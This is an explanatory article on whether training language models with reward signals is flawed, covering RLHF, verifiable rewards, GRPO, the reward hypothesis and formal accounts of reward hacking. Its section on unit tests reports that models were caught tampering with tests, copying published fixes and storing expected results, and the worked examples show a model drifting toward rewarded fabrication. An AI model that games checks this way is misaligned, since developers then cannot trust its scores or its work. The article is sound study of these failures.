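# Is training AI on reward signals fundamentally flawed? The critique and the replies

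## How AI models are trained on rewards, and what critics object to

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by letting it try things, giving each attempt a score, called the reward, and making the program more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now rely on RL as the second main stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text. Researchers disagree about whether that reliance is sound. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, presented its new model in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) as proof that RL for coding can keep growing with predictable gains. Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, also expects RL to keep growing but distrusts the rewards, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"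 for LLM training*.

The dispute involves three separate claims that are often conflated: that reward is the wrong kind of objective, that the rewards now in use are bad, and that reward training produces narrow models. A reward could be sound in principle but badly built in practice, and a model could be narrow even if all its rewards were well built.

### The stages of training

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Every stage of training adjusts the same parameters, but the stages differ in what the model works on and what counts as doing well.

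Pre-training comes first. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), an unusually full account of how one company built a model, describes a training run on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, books, academic papers and news. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody grades answers at this stage because the model is only predicting existing text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but Microsoft AI says that pre-training does not specify how the model should behave or how to carry out a long task.

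In most recipes, the next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, but the dataset is small and carefully chosen. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) distinguishes these two stages from RL by the source of the training data, which is a fixed outside collection in pre-training and SFT and the model's own output in RL.

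The older of the two main kinds of reward training for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers sets the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to the other. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of one means about 73%. At Microsoft AI, annotators instead score several answers side by side from 1 to 5, and the reward for an answer is the probability that the reward model assigns to a 5. In both versions, the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to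 read these new answers, because the reward is a prediction of human approval.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer, and gives no separate reward for the reasoning that led to it. For mathematics and science, Microsoft AI assembled more than five million problems from textbooks, papers, forums and competitions, most with a known answer. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the known one, using algebra software or, for answers that are harder to match, another AI model. For competitive programming, the check runs the model's code against test cases.

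The order of SFT and RL is not fixed. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by RL directly on the base model, with no imitation. DeepSeek used one reward for correct answers and another for placing the reasoning between set markers. Behaviors such as reflection and trying a second approach appeared during training, but the text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL for the successor, R1. Microsoft AI also started RL from a model that had not been trained on any worked reasoning traces. It trained three specialists (for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety), merged them by SFT on their outputs, and finished with a short round of RL.

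### How large the reward stage has become

In late 2024, post-training (everything after pre-training and the lengthening of the model's context) took under 0.2% of the computing for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU hours for it out of 2.788 million in total, where a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The share was larger for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counted 1,120,912 GPU hours for the shared base of the larger version and 96,561, or about 9% as much, for the preference training and RL that turned it into a reasoning model. Cursor says it used more computing power for the post-training of Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model, but it published no figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

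These ratios measure cost, which is a poor guide to how much a model changes. Most of the money is spent generating rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, from prompt to final answer. In the Olmo 3 reasoning run, generating rollouts used 87% of the post-training energy, and the processors that update the parameters were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for the next batch. The average rollout was more than 10,000 tokens long.

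Some evidence suggests that the growth is more than fashion. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula for how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between pre-training and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are very small by commercial standards, so the trend is only suggestive for large ones.

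### How a score changes the model

RL researchers call the model a policy: a rule that gives each possible action, here each possible answer, a probability. The policy-gradient method samples an answer from the policy and scores it. If the answer did better than expected, the method makes its tokens more probable, and if it did worse, less probable. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

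$$A(y)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$ is the probability of the token $y_t$ given the prompt $q$ and the tokens before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The advantage $A(y)$ sets the sign and size of the update.

"Better than expected" needs a yardstick. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind R1-Zero and, with adjustments, behind MAI-Thinking-1, takes it from the other answers to the same prompt:

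$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times, a group size that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used in its experiments. Two answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the six wrong answers earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update moves probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones.

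The same arithmetic for other results shows where the method has something to work with:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
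| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | none |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer when few of the model's other attempts at the problem succeed. But the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every answer in the group gets the same reward. Microsoft AI samples 128 answers per problem and trains only on problems where 10% to 80% of the answers succeed. The method therefore depends on a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible candidates from which RL could pick out the good ones.

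Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer of 3,000 tokens contains a 500-token false start that the model later abandoned, those 500 tokens also get +1.73. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the model may take thousands of actions before it produces a solution, and that the final score then becomes the training signal for all of them. Averaging over many groups partly corrects this, because the updates to a phrase that appears as often in wrong answers as in right ones roughly cancel.

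Another technique, clipping, keeps each update small. At the start of a Microsoft AI training run, an update gains nothing from raising a token's probability above 2.5 times its old value or lowering it below 0.4 times that value.

### Unit tests standing in for working code

An everyday example illustrates most of the remaining terms. A developer wants a function that counts the days between two dates. The intended goal is code that handles leap years correctly, works whichever date comes first, and is clear enough for the next programmer to maintain. No program can check all of that, so the developer writes unit tests, which are short programs that run the function on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

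The verifier is the program that runs the tests and decides whether the attempt passes. Its score, such as 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, is a proxy reward, a measurable score used in place of the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the goal as $r^*$ and the proxy as $\tilde r$, and calls the reward misspecified when $\tilde r$ fails to rank answers as $r^*$ would. This happens easily here, because a function that only stores the expected results of the five tests gets the same score as a correct one. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend and would not approve of.

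Real training uses more careful versions of the same setup. Microsoft AI built its coding tasks from repairs that programmers had made to public software. To earn the reward, the model has to make the tests that failed before the repair pass, without breaking the tests that already passed. The tests that decide the reward stay hidden until grading. The company still caught models looking up the published repair on the internet, retrieving it from the project's stored history, and tampering with the tests. It blocked the routes it found and used another model to monitor for new ones. It also found verifiable rewards less prone to hacking than non-verifiable ones, which gives some support to the defence of RLVR.

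Another common safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is a charge, subtracted from the reward, for moving the model's answer probabilities away from those it started with. Wang and colleagues give the standard RLHF objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

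where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Say the starting model would write the cheating date function once in 1,000 attempts, and the trained model now writes it every second time. Its probability has grown 500-fold. With $\beta$ at 0.05, each such answer carries a charge of 0.05 × ln 500 ≈ 0.31 against a reward of 1. Cheating has become less profitable and still pays. An honest solution that was just as rare at the start would carry the same charge, because the penalty measures distance and takes no account of quality. Some developers do without it: the objective that Microsoft AI printed has no KL term. Clipping, which that objective does have, limits each step but not the total distance travelled.

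A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One example is SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks on which MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8%. A benchmark may grade with unit tests much like those used in training, but its score does not change the model. Storing the expected results to pass a benchmark is evaluation cheating, and it makes the score misleading. If a model does the same thing during training, each success makes it more likely to do it again.

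### The objections

Two of the critics' objections apply to reward signals in general. The first is that a single number cannot express what people want from a model. The second is that a proxy that tracks the intended goal well at first will stop tracking it once the model is trained hard enough to maximize the proxy. Better engineering might postpone that failure, but only a direct measure of the intended goal would remove its cause.

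The other objections concern present practice: the rewards, tasks and methods that developers now use.

- A model that learns to cheat on flawed rewards will behave worse in other situations too.
- A pass-or-fail result at the end of a long attempt carries too little information to teach much.
- RL teaches the model nothing new and only makes it more reliable at what the base model could already do.
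- Developers pick training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, so scores rise faster than usefulness.
- Reward training on narrow tasks makes the whole model brittle, so that it does well on tasks like those it trained on and fails on modest variations.

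## Whether a single reward number can express a goal

The objection that one number cannot express what people want is older than language models. It is aimed at an assumption behind RL as a whole, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated in 2004 and which researchers call the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". To pursue any of them, on Sutton's view, is to maximize "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, and the expected value is the average over chance events. In symbols, an agent (the RL term for whatever chooses the actions) looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value

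$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late adds only about 0.35.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Most of the later work tries to define that phrase.

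### The claim that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), written when all four were at DeepMind, went further. It proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as a means of maximizing reward. A squirrel that only minimizes its hunger still has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are, so perception, memory and social skill need no separate rewards. Even with a trivial reward, such as +1 for every round pebble collected, an agent might end up studying the tides, inventing tools and founding a company that collects pebbles.

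"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as its main evidence. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet it discovered new openings in Go and learned to play safe when ahead.

The argument depends on two premises beyond the examples. The environment must be so rich that no unintelligent shortcut earns much reward, and some learning method must find the intelligent behavior. Silver and colleagues call the second premise a conjecture and don't guarantee how much experience the learning would take. AlphaZero is limited support for it, since they describe Go as a simple environment.

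"Reward Is Enough" also rightly separates its thesis from Sutton's older reward hypothesis. Reward could be enough to produce intelligence even if no reward expressed many human goals. An agent that became highly intelligent through rewards for collecting pebbles would confirm the 2021 thesis, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted something other than pebbles. The older hypothesis matters more to the dispute over how companies train AI now.

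### A wish that no reward per action can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that the hypothesis fails on one natural reading. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation, called the state, and the agent's action in it. They considered three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

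One of their examples has only two states, a left room and a right room. In each room the agent presses a red or a blue button, and either button moves it to the other room. The designer wants the agent to press different buttons in the two rooms but does not mind which button it presses in which room. Let the rewards for red and blue be $a$ and $b$ in the left room, and $c$ and $d$ in the right.

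| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Reward per round | If $a=d=1$ and $b=c=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | $a+d$ | 2 |
| blue | red | yes | $b+c$ | 0 |
| red | red | no | $a+c$ | 1 |
| blue | blue | no | $b+d$ | 1 |

The two acceptable policies together earn $a+b+c+d$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than either unacceptable one, the acceptable pair's total would be larger, which is impossible. In the typical attempt shown in the last column, one acceptable policy earns the most and the other earns the least. Discounting does not help, because the agent visits the rooms on the same schedule whatever it presses, so the discount changes both totals equally.

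A slightly different goal is easier to express. Suppose the designer objects only to pressing blue in both rooms. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue gives the three acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. But no reward can give the three acceptable policies equal totals and the fourth a lower one.

Abel and colleagues also measured how often such failures occur. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's wishes are not random sets of policies, so these shares are little evidence of how often a real goal would fail. A bigger problem for designers is their proof that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several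 environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

Adding memory to the state solves the two-room problem without changing the rooms or buttons. If the state includes the last button pressed as well as the room, the reward can be 1 whenever the new button differs from the last. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 for every press after the first, and both unacceptable ones earn nothing. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, credit a construction of this kind to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*. An algorithm in *Rewarding Behaviors* makes the conversion automatically for a class of rewards that depend on the past. However, adding memory can greatly increase the number of states.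 An agent that must remember its last ten presses needs 1,024 versions of each room and has to learn what to do in all of them.

### The conditions under which one number is enough

Bowling and colleagues turned the question round and asked which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

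- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet all four conditions have a utility function $u$, which gives each history a number and each gamble the average of its histories' numbers. The reward after each step can then be the change in utility. If the utility goes from 0 to 3, then 2, then 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to the final 7. So one number per step can express any goal that meets the four conditions, if the reward can depend on the whole history.

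A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For a first step $t$ followed by a history $h$, it amounts to

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Adding the same first step to the start of two histories adds the same reward to both and multiplies the gap between their total rewards by $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The gap can therefore shrink but never change sign. In the two rooms it has to change sign, because blue on the right is better after red on the left, and red on the right is better after blue on the left. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when all five conditions hold.

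How damaging this is depends on whether reasonable goals violate the conditions. Completeness is the most doubtful condition. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable, and being unable to rank two things is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must leave out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

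Independence fails for some ordinary-looking rules. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its average safety margin at or above zero. Plan A delivers 100 parcels with a margin of 0. Plan B delivers 300 with a margin of −1, which breaks the rule, so the firm prefers A. Plan C leaves the vans in the garage, delivering no parcels with a margin of +1. A coin toss between A and C averages 50 parcels, while a toss between B and C averages 150 with a margin of exactly 0, which the rule allows. The firm now prefers the option containing B. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and conclude that such constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. The result is fair but less decisive than it seems. One can blame the firm's rule for letting a day in the garage offset a dangerous day on the road. One can also keep the rule,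 as regulators do when they limit average pollution, and give up the claim that a single reward covers every sensible goal.

### Several numbers instead of one

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues gave the most direct reply to the 2021 thesis in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They argue that agents should receive a vector, a list with a separate reward for each objective. They note that animals have distinct drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoidance of pain, whose relative importance changes with circumstances.

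The mathematical argument against a single reward number concerns weighted sums. Suppose a taxi can be driven in three ways, each scored for speed and safety: reckless (10, 0), timid (0, 10) and balanced (4, 4). With a weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, balanced driving always scores 4, while the better extreme scores at least 5. No choice of weight ranks balanced driving first, although most passengers would prefer it.

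This is a trap for designers, and Silver and colleagues give weighted combinations as one example of what a scalar reward can represent. But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the taxi's reward at the end of the trip is the lower of its two scores, balanced driving gets 4 and both extremes get 0.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. Suppose trips differ by at most an hour, and the reward subtracts 100 points per accident and 1 per minute. This reward ranks all certain outcomes correctly. But a 0.5% risk of an accident lowers the expected reward by only half a point, so the agent will accept that risk to save a minute. Someone with a truly strict priority would refuse at any odds, which violates the continuity condition. Few people are that strict in practice, since every car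 journey trades some risk for time.

A vector of rewards can express more than a single number. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards captures it. In the two rooms, it is enough to count red and blue presses separately and require at least one of each per round. Bowling and colleagues answer that the extra power always comes from breaking at least one of their conditions. In the two rooms, for example, an agent that tosses a coin at the start between all red and all blue also averages one of each per round. If the requirement applies to averages, this agent meets it without ever doing what the designer wanted.

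In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson, Vamplew and colleagues, who advocate vectors, concede that the user's final benefit from a policy is a scalar. But they argue that developers often cannot specify it at the time of training. A vector lets them choose the trade-off after training. If the taxi company later decides that safety matters more, an agent that learned about speed and safety separately can adapt quickly, whereas a total of 10 doesn't show whether the driving was reckless or timid. Vamplew and colleagues add that separate scores make it easier to explain a bad decision and correct the trade-off behind it.

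They also consider the reply that an agent could develop inner rewards, as animals evolved hunger and pain because these helped them reproduce. They accept that this is possible but think it more practical to build the separate objectives in. They recommend several objectives partly for safety, and compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Their safety argument is less convincing, because a list of objectives protects only the things that someone remembered to include.

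### Critics who want more learning from reward

Silver and Sutton also criticize today's language models, but from the opposite side of the debate. According to The Decoder, their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) calls for a shift from building on human knowledge to building systems that improve by acting in the world. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that they see such systems as the path to superhuman intelligence. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on the same idea.

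Silver and Sutton object to RLHF because its reward is a person's judgement of an answer before anyone has acted on it. A rater comparing two plans for insulating a house can pick the more convincing one, even if it works less well. The heating bills of people who followed the plans would be evidence of which one works. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measured consequences like these over long streams of experience. A heating bill is still only a proxy, because it also falls when people leave the house cold.

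The essay addresses this with two levels. The top level is an objective that represents human goals, and below it a reward function selects and combines the measurements. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post, objects that the essay does not explain which measurements should count or which should prevail when two conflict. The objection is sound, because the top level has to contain the trade-offs that Vamplew and colleagues want to keep visible, and those trade-offs have to come from a small amount of human guidance.

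Sutton's other complaint, made in interviews in 2025 and 2026, is that imitating people leaves a model without a goal. The reasoning was already in the 2021 paper, which argues that prediction can help an agent understand its experience but gives no principle for choosing actions. A model that predicts the next word of a web page can be right or wrong, but it cannot affect the text. Imitation also tends not to go beyond what people already do. Silver and colleagues remark that a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a page for a talk by Sutton from the Canadian institute Amii, describes the alternative as moving beyond learning solely from human data.

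This criticism applies to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and it counts in favor of the reward stage. Imitation also contributes more than the criticism implies, since even R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning, depended on what its base model could already do.

### What remains of the objection for language models

The two-room problem mostly does not arise within a single answer. A language model chooses each token based on the prompt and everything it has written so far, so its state includes the memory that was missing in that example. The reward can also depend on the entire rollout.

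The same problem arises across conversations. A developer may accept either British or American spelling but want the model to use the same one with every user. If each conversation is scored separately, the scores can't favor both consistent choices over a mixture, as in the two-room example. The developer can solve this by picking British spelling and rewarding it. That fix doesn't work for fairness, because whether a model is harsher on one party's politicians than on another's depends on how it answers about both, so the score has to compare answers across conversations.

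Completeness is a deeper problem because one reward has to represent many people's preferences. Suppose half the annotators strongly prefer answer A and the other half strongly prefer answer B. A standard reward model learns to predict that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and it gives both the same score. It would do the same if no annotator cared which answer was chosen, so the disagreement is lost before RL begins.

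The mathematics supports Sutton for goals with a settled ranking, because a suitable reward exists if it may depend on enough of the history. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing one when all five conditions hold. The algorithm takes the complete set of preferences as input, which a developer who wants "code that the next programmer can maintain" does not have.

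## Why a good proxy fails when it is optimised hard

Developers cannot supply a complete set of preferences, so they train on a proxy. Critics object that even a good proxy fails once training maximizes it hard enough. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

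### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. Answer A is correct, B is vague but harmless, and C is a polished fabrication that gets the highest score from the reward model.

| Answer | True value | Proxy score | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 50% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 49% |
| C | 0 | 0.95 | 1% |

Across the starting model's answers, the proxy score and the true value have a correlation of about 0.95. A developer who had people check 1,000 of those answers would see close agreement, because only about ten would be C. But a model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would always give C, whose true value is zero.

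Training does not jump straight to that answer. Under a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability $p_0(y)$ by an exponential of its proxy score $s(y)$:

$$p_b(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/b}.$$

Here $b$ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, written as $\beta$ in the RLHF objective. Lowering $b$ means optimizing the proxy harder.

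| $b$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 7% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1% | 8% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The proxy score rises in every row. The true value peaks at about 0.93, near $b = 0.13$, and then collapses. A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, while C's is only 0.15 higher than A's, so moderate optimization mostly replaces B with A. Only harder optimization replaces A with C:

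$$\frac{p_b(C)}{p_b(A)} = \frac{0.01}{0.5}\,e^{0.15/b}.$$

C starts out 50 times rarer than A, but as $b$ shrinks, the exponential eventually outgrows any fixed starting gap. The two answers become equally common at $b \approx 0.038$. If C had started at one in a million, this would happen at $b \approx 0.011$.

The correlation between the proxy and the true value changes as the model changes. Among the answers given at $b = 0.1$ it is about −0.57, because B has almost disappeared and the model mostly chooses between A and the higher-scoring C. Further optimization raises the true value only while its covariance with the proxy, measured on the model's current answers, is positive. A high correlation before training therefore guarantees only that the first small step will help.

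Wang and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why proxies give high scores to answers like C. A reward model combines truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Optimisation then pushes the model being trained toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. The hypothesis fits the example, because annotators will have compared few answers of a kind that the starting model gives 1% of the time.

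### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

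Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement under the proxy but is actually a loss. "Always give A" and "always give C" are such a pair. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained a model on the proxy.

The first theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. Over that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and therefore useless.

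The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often each state and action occurs. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the (discounted) number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

With a single prompt, these counts are the probabilities of A, B and C. If the developer discovers the fabrications and cuts C's proxy score to 0.1, the proxy ranks the three answers correctly. But a model that gives A 25% of the time and C 75% of the time has a higher true value than one that always gives B (0.25 against 0.2) and a lower proxy score (0.275 against 0.3), so the rewards are still hackable. To prevent this, the proxy has to match the relative distances between the answers' true values as well as their order. B's true value lies a fifth of the way from C's to A's, so its proxy score would have to lie a fifth of the way too, at exactly 0.24.

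Policies with the same expected reward lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. Unless the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward are parallel, some small change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Any set of policies with volume in that space includes two policies that differ by such a change. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because those sets also have volume.

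Under the theorem, a small reversal counts the same as a disastrous one. The mixture above differs from B by 0.05 in true value, whereas switching from A to C loses all of it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

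A finite set of policies leaves less room for reversals. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no change in the robot's choice of rooms raises the proxy while lowering the true value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner, so the rewards are hackable.

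Their second theorem extends the good case to any true reward and any finite set of policies with different visit counts. Some useful proxy is then unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies, for example, always lie on one line, and a proxy that tells the two policies apart either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that order.

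The correction is minor, but the theorem is less reassuring than it seems. If the model can either always give B or mix A and C in steps of 1%, it has 102 policies to choose from. When the proxy scores A at 0.8 and C at 0.1, it is unhackable only if it scores B between 0.233 and 0.247. The more finely a model can vary its behavior, the more closely the proxy must copy the true reward to be unhackable.

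*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking by its result. The definition uses a reference policy, such as the model before reward training, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on that policy's behavior. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the example, that happens only when $b$ falls below about 0.043 and the true value drops under 0.60. This definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training made the model worse. But it misses some bad behavior. At $b = 0.05$ the model fabricates 29% of its answers instead of 1%, and this is not hacking under the definition because the gain from replacing B with A outweighs the loss.

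### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Having people grade every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human graders. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

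They compared two ways of optimizing. One was RL. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d), \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d).$$

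The constant $\alpha$ measures how much the proxy helps at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that help wears off. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for drifting.) The RL curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ with a gain of about 1.4, and the gain is gone by $d \approx 7.4$.

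The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score a policy would reach when optimised against a proxy of a given size. As KL divergence increased, the gold score rose and later fell more slowly under RL than under best-of-$n$. The two methods gave similar gold scores at the same proxy score.

Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but were no more prone to overoptimisation. Their gold scores peaked at about the same distance, with a similar gap between proxy and gold. This is evidence against the view, shared by Wang and colleagues, that hacking gets worse as models get smarter, at least for this kind of hacking. The result for the KL penalty is less favourable to defenders of reward training. The penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score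 at that distance.

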